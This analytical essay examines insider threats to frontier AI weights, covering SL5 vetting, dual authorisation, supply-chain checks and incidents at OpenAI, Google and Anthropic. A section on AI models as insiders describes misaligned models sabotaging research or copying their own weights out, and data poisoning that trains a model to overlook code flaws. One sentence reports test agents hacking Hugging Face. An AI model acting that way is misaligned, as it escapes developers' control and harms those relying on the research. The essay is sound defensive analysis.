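The 0.45% figure is too low if one recruit makes another more likely. Friends and relatives recruited some of the spies in Herbig's study. If a recruit among the 20 has a 10% chance of persuading a colleague to help, the chance of two or more recruits rises to about 1.4%, three times the original figure.

Coercion can make the recruitment of two employees even less independent. If each has a 0.5% chance of being recruited independently, the chance of both being recruited is 0.5% × 0.5%, or one in 40,000. The thieves in Northern Ireland who held two bank managers' families hostage forced both managers to help in a single operation. A similar plan with only a 1% chance of working would still be 400 times as likely to secure both employees as independent recruitment. Two-person rules are therefore a better defence against a lone volunteer than against a state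 willing to use force.

Less violent pressure can have a similar effect. If five of the 20 have parents in the attacking state, its security service could decide to pressure all five at once.

The government guidance reproduced in the draft suggests rotating dual-authorisation duties to make collusion harder, but rotation can eventually pair two people whom a state has recruited. If 20 people work in ten fixed pairs, two recruits have about a 5% chance of being partners. If a computer draws new pairs at random for every shift, they will work together once in 19 shifts on average, so a patient state would probably get its opportunity within a couple of months. Fixed pairs avoid this but give two people years to become close, which makes it easier for one to recruit the other. Requiring approval from someone outside the pair, as RAND does for full copies, helps in both cases.

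### The personnel rules in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), according to how much access it gives to the weights and to critical systems.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A detailed background form, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits and a confidentiality agreement |
| SenL-3 | Also reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
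| SenL-4 | Also verified interviews with the employee and referees, notice of travel, and acceptance of dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 (weight custodians) | Also intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems, special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. An insider-threat team combines information from security, legal and human-resources staff, and can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear.

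These rules address some of the methods used in earlier espionage cases. The GE Aviation engineer whom Xu Yanjun cultivated had travelled to China to give a talk, and a duty to report foreign contacts and travel might have alerted his employer to the trip sooner. But the rules depend partly on people answering honestly. Benjamin Bishop, the contractor in Hawaii, was required to disclose his relationship with a Chinese student but hid her identity.

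Dual authorisation means that no one can carry out a sensitive action alone. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two people must be a SenL-5 custodian. The system should enforce this technically, for example by giving each person only part of a cryptographic key, so that a confident employee can't talk a colleague into skipping the procedure.

Two-person integrity applies the same idea to physical presence. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the hardened areas (Red Zones) without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A SenL-5 holder must continuously escort everyone else, including vendors and SenL-4 staff, and log what they do. Keeping two custodians on duty in one room around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time staff.

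An escort stops a technician from wandering but may not understand the repair. For example, a custodian who knows how to train models may not know whether a cooling engineer is attaching the right sensor. The developer would need escorts with relevant technical knowledge, or a second technician from another firm to check the work. The paper also leaves open how to separate the power, cooling and fire-suppression systems shared by different Red Zones. Someone who services shared equipment from outside might affect a secure room without entering it.

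The escort rule also makes it harder to keep the most trusted group small. Red Zones contain the whole isolated network, including the offices where researchers use it. If 300 researchers at SenL-4 worked there and each custodian could escort ten, the developer would need 30 custodians on every shift. It could instead clear the researchers to SenL-5, but then 300 more people would have unescorted access. Neither option fits easily with keeping the most trusted group in the "low tens". The developer can still allow a much smaller group to copy the weights, so it needs separate limits on who can enter the building and who can reach the weights.

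### What a private employer can't find out

Thiergart and colleagues say their scheme is the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government clearance, and admit that it may not be enough. The background form copies the one the US government uses for clearances, but the developer can check the answers only against sources that a private company may lawfully use. An intelligence service might know that an applicant's former supervisor works for a foreign ministry, but the developer wouldn't know unless the government shared that information.

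The authors suggest involving the government through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legislation. Any of these could help, but government vetting fails too. Ames, Hanssen and Montes all held clearances, as did 57% of the Americans in Herbig's study who began spying after 1990. This shows that many spies pass the checks or turn to spying afterwards, though it doesn't measure how many vetting kept out. Someone who turns a week after his SenL-5 screening won't be screened again for about a year.

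American law also limits a developer's ability to exclude people by nationality. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin, and the Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids them to favour citizens over refugees and many permanent residents. Both laws make exceptions for certain security requirements imposed by the government, but a company that voluntarily adopts a stricter policy generally can't rely on them. A classified contract could therefore change whom a developer may lawfully exclude, as well as what it can learn about them.

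The draft lists equivalent screening for non-US citizens and foreign offices as an open question, although the government text it reproduces mentions citizenship and nationality as possible criteria for screening outside suppliers' developers. Such screening is difficult in practice because the state the AI developer is worried about holds some of the records, so a clean police certificate from that state proves little about an applicant who grew up there.

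Nationality is also a poor guide to who will spy. Hall, Greenglass and Montes were American citizens. Having relatives within reach of a foreign security service may better indicate who is exposed to coercion, and American-born engineers can have such relatives too. Offering these employees help and a safe way to report threats would probably work better for a developer than treating them as suspects.

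Thiergart and colleagues question whether monitoring current staff is feasible under California's laws on privacy and background checks and Illinois's law on biometric data. California's laws matter most because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there.

Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or site manager would also certify its own buildings, whereas in government an outside authority approves a secure facility. The authors ask whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A manager under pressure to open a data centre on time has a reason to be lenient.

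### Checking hardware before it enters

The supply-chain rules apply well before delivery. The developer keeps a list of its suppliers, ranks them by importance, and requires them to pass its security terms on to their subcontractors. It buys critical parts from more than one supplier where it can. Outside engineers who develop components also receive a sensitivity level, so vetting extends to people who may never visit the site.

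When accelerators arrive, the developer tests a sample to check that their security features work. Sampling is much better at detecting a fault in every chip than a targeted attack on a few. If a state has altered ten accelerators in a delivery of 10,000, testing 100 at random has about a 10% chance of including one of them. Testing 1,000 raises this to 65%, but a good backdoor might still pass the test. For critical components, the draft therefore adds physical inspection before first use and at intervals afterwards, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

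Accelerators also need protection after installation, because the weights must be unencrypted while the chip uses them. The draft calls for sensors that detect tampering and, possibly, circuits that erase the data in response. According to RAND, attackers can drill into protected hardware, dissolve its casing with acid or disrupt its clock signal, but probably only large organisations that regularly attack hardware have the expertise. A top-priority state operation could include people with that expertise.

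Because of the cap, an altered chip is of little use for theft on its own, but it could leak a key, damage the model or help an accomplice unlock a drive.

### AI models as insiders

Thiergart and colleagues also treat AI models as possible insiders. A model inside the isolated network may write code, review other people's code and plan experiments, so it has authorised access much as an employee does. The authors worry that a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend) or a compromised one might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the network.

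A state could compromise a model without recruiting anyone by placing text on public websites, hoping that the developer collects it as training data and that it trains the model to overlook a certain kind of flaw when reviewing code. The draft's screening of outside data might miss such text. If this attack became reliable, a state blocked by the site's isolation might put more effort into tampering with training data than into recruiting people.

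Many of the same barriers apply whether a person or a model tries to steal the weights. A cap on outbound data slows both equally. The rack shielding would also help if a model learned to send signals by varying its hardware's radio emissions, which the paper describes as possible.

Dual authorisation works less well when both reviewers are copies of one model, because they share the same weights and a flaw in one is probably in the other. If the model has a 0.5% chance of a hidden flaw, the chance that both copies have it is also about 0.5%, compared with one in 40,000 for two independent people, each with the same 0.5% risk. Two human reviewers also lose some independence if both rely on the same model to explain the code. A developer would do better to pair a model with a person who checks the code without its help.

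The first version of the standard contains no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, and the authors expect to add some later.

### Where RAND's experts agreed and disagreed

RAND's 2024 study draws on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts, and only two specialised in insider threats.

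With their help, RAND rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each of its 38 attack vectors was for each of the five classes of attacker. Eight vectors were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for one or both of the two strongest. The study's text describes which attackers can use the main human, physical and air-gap routes.

| Route | RAND's judgement |
|---|---|
| Leaving an infected USB device at the site | Fairly easy, and likely to work unless staff or systems reject unknown devices |
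| Extortion | Available even to minor criminals, but states can also jail people or threaten their families |
| Placing a candidate for a job | Much costlier, but more effective at securing reliable and extensive access |
| Crossing an air gap | Harder than attacking a connected system, with significant precedent |
| Armed break-in | Costlier and riskier than a quiet intrusion, and easier to trace |
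| Military seizure | Only for states and exceptionally large criminal groups, and likely to bring serious retaliation |

These judgements and scores don't measure how well the routes would work against an isolated site. RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only basic security, unless the attack was aimed at a particular defence. An attack counted as successful even if it only brought the thief closer to the weights. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, so each score is a rough summary of a few opinions.

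The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking. Their views on human intelligence, physical access, supply chains and air gaps varied much more, and they disagreed more about strong attackers than weak ones. The estimates are therefore least certain for the attacks most relevant to displacement. The experts generally agreed, however, that insiders are a significant risk and deserve significant effort.

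They disagreed more about what would stop a leading state. Some thought that RAND's SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. Strict isolation adds little protection if either group is right. RAND based its SL4 and SL5 benchmarks on the assumption that the truth is somewhere between these two views.

RAND advises developers not to leave their defences weak against any category of attack. Extra spending against malicious code, for example, "does not compensate for gaps" in physical security or in defences against recruiters. This advice makes sense only if attackers who are stopped on one route will find and use a gap in another.

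RAND built a similar assumption into its feasibility scores. The experts had to judge whether an attacker would be willing to use a method "when necessary to steal model weights". A high score for bribery therefore depends on the assumption that a state will bribe people if it has to, so the scores are not evidence that isolation would make states do so.

The advice doesn't require displacement in the strict sense, either. A state that has always hacked and recruited at the same time would exploit a weak vetting programme without changing its plans. RAND's experts agree that a neglected human route is dangerous, but they don't estimate how much more often states would use it after isolation.

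### What has changed since 2024

The draft standard takes a position on some of the questions that divided RAND's experts. It makes a hardware cap on output central to the design, although RAND's interviewees disagreed about whether such limits work. It sets no maximum number of custodians and relies on job levels, signed code and escorts to control access. It also gives more attention to AI models as insiders, on the expectation that models will do much of the research at the developers that need SL5.

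Personnel security has advanced less. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 would probably require help from the national-security community, and two years later Thiergart and colleagues still list the limits of private vetting among their main open questions. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level, with personnel security, hardware and software among its main strands. Nevo co-wrote the RAND study, so the proposal continues that work and is not an independent check on it.

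Some of the design may now be being tested in practice. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says in its profile of Thiergart that her team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers. A mock site can show whether guards find a hidden drive or whether researchers can work under a tight cap, but not how many real employees a foreign service could recruit.

The SL5 Task Force thinks that on the current path AI systems will probably automate AI research before SL5 exists. A developer that had to catch up quickly might disconnect its network in a weekend and then need many months to interview and screen hundreds of staff. During those months, it would be better protected against hacking, but its defences against the recruitment of insiders would be mostly unchanged. The draft allows provisional access during vetting if other controls compensate for the risk.

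## What has happened at AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Leading AI developers now keep their weights apart from some of their other systems, but the isolation they describe publicly falls well short of that in the SL5 draft. Outsiders have repeatedly got into their ordinary networks, and insiders have taken confidential material. The incidents so far therefore happened while remote routes were still open.

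### How isolated the weights are now

Anthropic described its defences in some detail in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protection for its Claude Opus 4 model. Two people have to authorise access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold them. The SL5 draft's output cap rests on the same idea, but Anthropic applies it to a network that still has outside connections. Anthropic said the measures were aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers. They were not meant to stop states that target the company specifically, or sophisticated insiders with lasting access to systems that process the weights, who are the people such a state would most like to recruit.

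OpenAI has also partly isolated its systems. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had moved some of its proprietary technology onto offline computers and blocked outside connections unless someone approved them. In a Reuters report on its security, carried by The Indian Express in November 2026, OpenAI said that its main code repository, which holds most of its code, does not contain model weights, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls.

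Neither company describes an air-gapped store for all its weights. Offline storage can protect backups and unreleased models, but not the copies used to serve customers over the internet.

Some of the isolation that developers describe is meant to restrict the model itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes containing models in sandboxes during research. A sandbox limits what a model can reach, which matters because OpenAI's own test agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer. It doesn't necessarily limit who can reach the model's weights.

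None of the incidents below is a publicly confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state. As with breaches of classified networks, the lack of public cases is weak evidence that none has happened.

Weights have leaked in other ways. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and somebody posted them online about a week after Meta announced the model. In January 2024 a compressed version of an older model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Neither leak required hacking the developer, because people outside the company already had legitimate copies. Anyone, including states, could download the leaked weights, but no state is known to have arranged either leak.

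### Remote routes still work

In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack messaging channels that were open to the whole company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, had already written an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and shared it with some board members after the hack.

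The security firm Hacktron AI says that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems that included OpenAI's main code repository. Anyone at OpenAI with access to that repository could read the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but they can now use an AI agent to search it.

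In late October another security firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked Anthropic and read Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic's spokesperson said the data included some business contact details and basic user records, which sounds much less serious. Both statements could be true if each side mentioned only part of what Cathedral saw.

Neither firm is reported to have reached any weights. But a state's hackers could presumably do what three security researchers did with a commercial model. As long as that remains possible, a state can try to steal a developer's code or internal discussions without recruiting an engineer, so isolation has not yet created the expected incentive to switch to insiders, contractors or hardware.

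### Linwei Ding at Google

Insiders have also taken material during the same period. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. According to his indictment, he avoided immediate detection by copying text from the files into the Notes app on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. In December 2023 he had a colleague scan his badge at the entrance to a Google building to make him appear to be at work while he was in China. Google did not find the year of uploads until the end of that month, after he had resigned.

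The files described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and the network cards that connect them in its supercomputing centres. None of the trade secrets in the charges was a set of model weights, but the files would have been useful to someone building a data centre to train a model.

While employed at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He also applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, saying he wanted to help China build computing infrastructure of an international standard.

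In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Indian Express reported that he stole thousands of pages on behalf of China, and a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint said he gave the material to China. But to convict him of economic espionage, jurors had to find that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled, not that an intelligence service had recruited him. He may have been more like the volunteers in Herbig's study than the aviation employees whom Xu Yanjun cultivated.

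The verdict establishes that Ding, an insider, stole AI secrets to benefit a state, but not that anyone turned to him because a network route was blocked. He used the network to get the files out. If Google had kept them on a system with no outside connection, he would have had to photograph thousands of pages or carry out a drive. Isolation would therefore have made his theft harder, as in the model where the human-enabled route depends on a network exit.

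### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors say the recorder was concealed in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days.

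The company then put a camera in the room. According to the FBI, it recorded an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, entering on 5 October and checking behind the television. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that later that day security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

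Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with one offence, intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*.

Prosecutors also allege that he prepared extensively, repeatedly asking Codex, an OpenAI tool available to staff, about meeting rooms, calendars and the company's dealings with Saudi Arabia. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* adds that, according to investigators, he used his wife's account with an AI chatbot to research how to build a continuous recorder that switched on when someone spoke and encrypted its memory card. If that is right, an engineer using a chatbot made a bug that a spy agency might once have had to supply.

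The table compares the two sides' accounts. Its sources are Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying the Financial Times; ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026); and Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*.

| Subject | Prosecutors' account | Defence's account |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Over 160 hours of audio on his laptop, including dozens of meetings in three weeks and at least one between OpenAI and a foreign government | He was an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions |
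| Saudi officials | He was in contact with the communications minister and looked for details of OpenAI's meetings with that ministry | The government has no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence |
| Saudi job offer | A member of the royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture | He planned to return to the Bay Area and was about to become a US citizen |
| One-way tickets for 12 October | He was days away from fleeing | He bought them more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, to spend parental leave in Saudi Arabia |
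| His family's departure after the arrest | A Saudi military officer booked the flight | The officer is a relative by marriage, and his wife had to leave by 12 October under immigration rules |
| Electronic devices at his home | Investigators found several | They monitor heating, water use and the cat's litter box |

No court has yet decided which account is true. On 19 October Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay any bond in full, which would have left Alfozan with little to lose by fleeing.

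By late November, espionage looked less likely. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that the engineer had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. On 24 November Judge Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

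At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. This may be consistent with the earlier statement, because an engineer can have trade-secret material on a computer without having stolen it. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, although the defence plans to ask for a delay.

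Even if prosecutors prove that Alfozan made every recording, the public evidence doesn't show why he made them. He might have been gathering information for the Saudi government. He might also have wanted it for his own career, since he was a partner in a Saudi investment fund and the venture courting him would have competed in the same field. Prosecutors say he told his royal contact that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his shares had vested. If that is true, the shares gave him a reason to stay at the company but didn't make him loyal to it.

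OpenAI called the device sophisticated and designed to evade detection, but the account relayed by Antena 3 describes it as rudimentary, so the device's quality doesn't settle the matter either.

OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" at that time of Alfozan improperly accessing or removing model weights, source code or customer data, according to KSAT's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). It made the statement four days after the arrest, while the FBI was still investigating, and it had an interest in reassuring customers. But a microphone in a meeting room would be poorly suited to stealing weights, though it could collect plans, negotiating positions and research ideas.

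The case is no better evidence of displacement than Ding's. Neither man is known to have accessed isolated weights, and outsiders were still getting into OpenAI's internal systems two months before the recorder appeared. If Saudi Arabia turned out to be behind the recorder, the case would show a state using an insider while remote routes were open, as states have long done. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, received 42 months in prison after a jury found in 2022 that he had spied for Saudi Arabia, which wanted information about its critics' accounts. His conviction shows that Saudi Arabia has paid an insider at an American technology company before, but it isn't evidence against Alfozan.

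### Copying a model through its answers

A state or company that can't get a model's weights may still be able to reproduce some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had greatly improved several small models by training them on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model.

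Someone without permission can do the same with a competitor's public model. They send it a large number of questions, store the answers, and train their own model (the student) to produce those answers. For each one, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−Σ log p(next token | question, answer so far)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the stored answer, and p is the probability that the student gives to the token the original model actually produced. The sum is small when the student would have written nearly the same answer. The student never receives the original's weights. It ends up with different weights that behave similarly on the kinds of question in the collection, and possibly much worse on others.

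American developers made several accusations of this kind in 2026. In February, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In a memo to a congressional committee the same month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. On 30 September, the day its staff found the recorder, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a coordinated distillation campaign, according to its *Security* news page.

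DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when it told *Nature*'s reviewers of its R1 paper that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It accepted that the web pages used in training probably contained text written by other AI systems. That answer concerns only R1 and doesn't address the accusations of 2026.

Outsiders can't easily check the accusations because the evidence is in the accusers' own account records. Both American companies would also benefit from tighter restrictions on their Chinese competitors. Nor can outsiders tell from the numbers how much the copying helped. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If each of the 150,000 exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would add about 0.001% to that total. But a small set of well-chosen examples can matter a lot late in training, as DeepSeek's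 own 800,000 examples did.

Distillation is cheap. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens, all 16 million exchanges would cost about $240,000. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost about $78 million. Distillation also needs no insider or break-in, so a state that can't reach the weights might well try it before recruiting anyone. However, the accused are companies, and Anthropic's figures don't show that the Chinese government told them to do it. Anyone with an account can query a public model, so the companies could have done this whether or not the weights were isolated.

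Isolation does protect a model used only internally, because outsiders have no account to abuse. An insider could still collect its answers, and an output cap protects those much less than it protects the weights. Those 16 million exchanges come to roughly 12 billion English words, which a line of one megabit a second could carry in about a week. RAND's stricter example would limit output to about 100 words a second for a two-terabyte model, and at that rate the transfer would take nearly four years. To guard against distillation by an insider, a developer therefore needs a much lower cap than it would need to protect the weights alone, or it needs to monitor what people ask.

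### Methods that nobody can lock in a room

Discoveries that make training more efficient are another target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues noted in their July 2026 study for RAND that a developer can't isolate these discoveries the way it can isolate a file of weights. The discoveries are spread across people's memories, documents, code and conversations.

Suppose a researcher discovers that ordering the training data differently cuts the cost of a $200 million training run by 30%. A competitor that learned this could save $60 million on a similar run, and the secret might fit on a sticky note. The competitor would still need engineers who could make it work at scale, so insights are often worth more to a country with strong AI developers than to one without them.

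OpenAI is an example of how far such knowledge can spread. Staff used to keep much of their research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing code. Some of them told Reuters, as The Indian Express reported, that they feared a motivated outsider could find crucial information there. OpenAI and one of those staff members said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work. Restricting it further has a drawback, because developers have kept a fairly open research culture to attract good researchers and help them build on each other's ideas, much as Oppenheimer wanted at Los Alamos.

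A recording device is well suited to capturing this kind of secret. At 150 words a minute, 160 hours of continuous talk would be about 1.4 million words. The transcript would take little more than a minute to send over a one-megabit line, and a person could carry it out on any memory card. Rules that protect a weight enclave would not protect a conversation in an ordinary meeting room a few floors away.

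People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Mint reports that Apple and OpenAI are in litigation over claims that departing employees took confidential files, and that xAI made a similar claim against an engineer who went to OpenAI. These disputes involve rival companies, not states, but a state can also learn a good deal without asking anyone to steal, by openly hiring a leading developer's former employees through a company it supports.

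Ding's documents, the Slack channels and the recorded meetings all contained this kind of knowledge. Attackers may want it more than weights, but a simpler explanation is that developers guard it less, so an intruder or a curious employee finds it first. If developers isolate their weights without also protecting their methods better, the gap in protection will grow, and so will a state's incentive to approach staff for methods instead of weights.

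### Vendors, customers and contractors

A developer can lose data through a supplier without being attacked itself. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, which analysed website use for OpenAI, and copied the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some of OpenAI's business customers. OpenAI said its own systems were not affected and stopped using Mixpanel. The stolen records did not include model weights, but they would help someone write a convincing phishing email to those customers.

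In a more serious case, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, partly through one member's work for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic had made the model available only to selected organisations, and said it was investigating a claim of access through a vendor's systems. Unlike possession of the weights, access through someone else's account ends when the developer closes the account. Until then, the user can ask questions and keep the answers, and distillation requires no more access than that.

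These cases and the Mistral leak suggest that the number of a developer's own employees is a poor guide to how many people could help an attacker. They don't suggest that states have begun to prefer vendors, because nobody has publicly linked any of the three to a state, and attackers were breaking into suppliers long before anyone proposed isolating weights.

### What companies and governments have done

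OpenAI was training its staff to deal with spies before it found the recorder. In one training scenario described by Mint, a spy with a child befriends an OpenAI employee at a playground and asks about work. The company warns employees about offers of money and agents who use sex or romance. It tells them not to wear its logo outside the office, and to wipe whiteboards in case kitchen or cleaning staff have been compromised. Anthropic and Google have given employees similar warnings.

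These scenarios show what the companies fear, but not how often it happens. Randy Watt, who runs a firm that assesses security threats for companies, told the newspaper that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there". There may be others, but one arrest isn't enough evidence for that number, and his firm sells protection against the threat he describes.

In August 2026 the executive in charge of an internal security programme at OpenAI reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to it, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. On 2 November OpenAI announced that Cathedral, a firm that had said days earlier that it had hacked Anthropic, would use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defences. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that such efforts will go far enough, because he thinks AI leaders facing tough competition care more about speed than security,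 even against hostile states.

The American government presented the Alfozan case as a matter of national security from the start. The FBI's director called protecting advanced AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, and the Director of National Intelligence linked the arrest to the government's new Super Intelligence Force. The Justice Department said the prosecution supported a presidential memorandum on safeguarding American work on superintelligence. These statements came before prosecutors acknowledged that they knew of no evidence of espionage. Some officials also see employing Chinese nationals at AI companies as a vulnerability, according to Mint, although China supplies much of the world's best AI talent and excluding it would slow the companies down.

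More attention from the FBI and more searches of meeting rooms will probably uncover more insider cases. If a developer isolates its weights during the same years, known cases will rise after isolation even if no state changes its behaviour. OpenAI found the recorder during a routine check, so the discovery date depended on when OpenAI looked as well as when somebody planted the device.

Other new policies increase the number of people with access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models from inside the company. Depending on the evaluation, assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code and training data. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they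 give the assessors less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

Such access helps outsiders discover a dangerous model or a false safety claim, but it makes it harder to keep the trusted group small. If each of the four organisations sent six people, and all 24 could copy the weights, a group of 20 custodians would grow to 44. At the earlier illustrative recruitment chance of 0.5% per person, the chance of at least one recruit would rise from 9.5% to about 20%. OpenAI has not said that any assessor can copy weights, and an assessor can do most of this work through an interface that returns only results. The type of access the company provides will therefore matter more to a would-be thief than the number of assessors.
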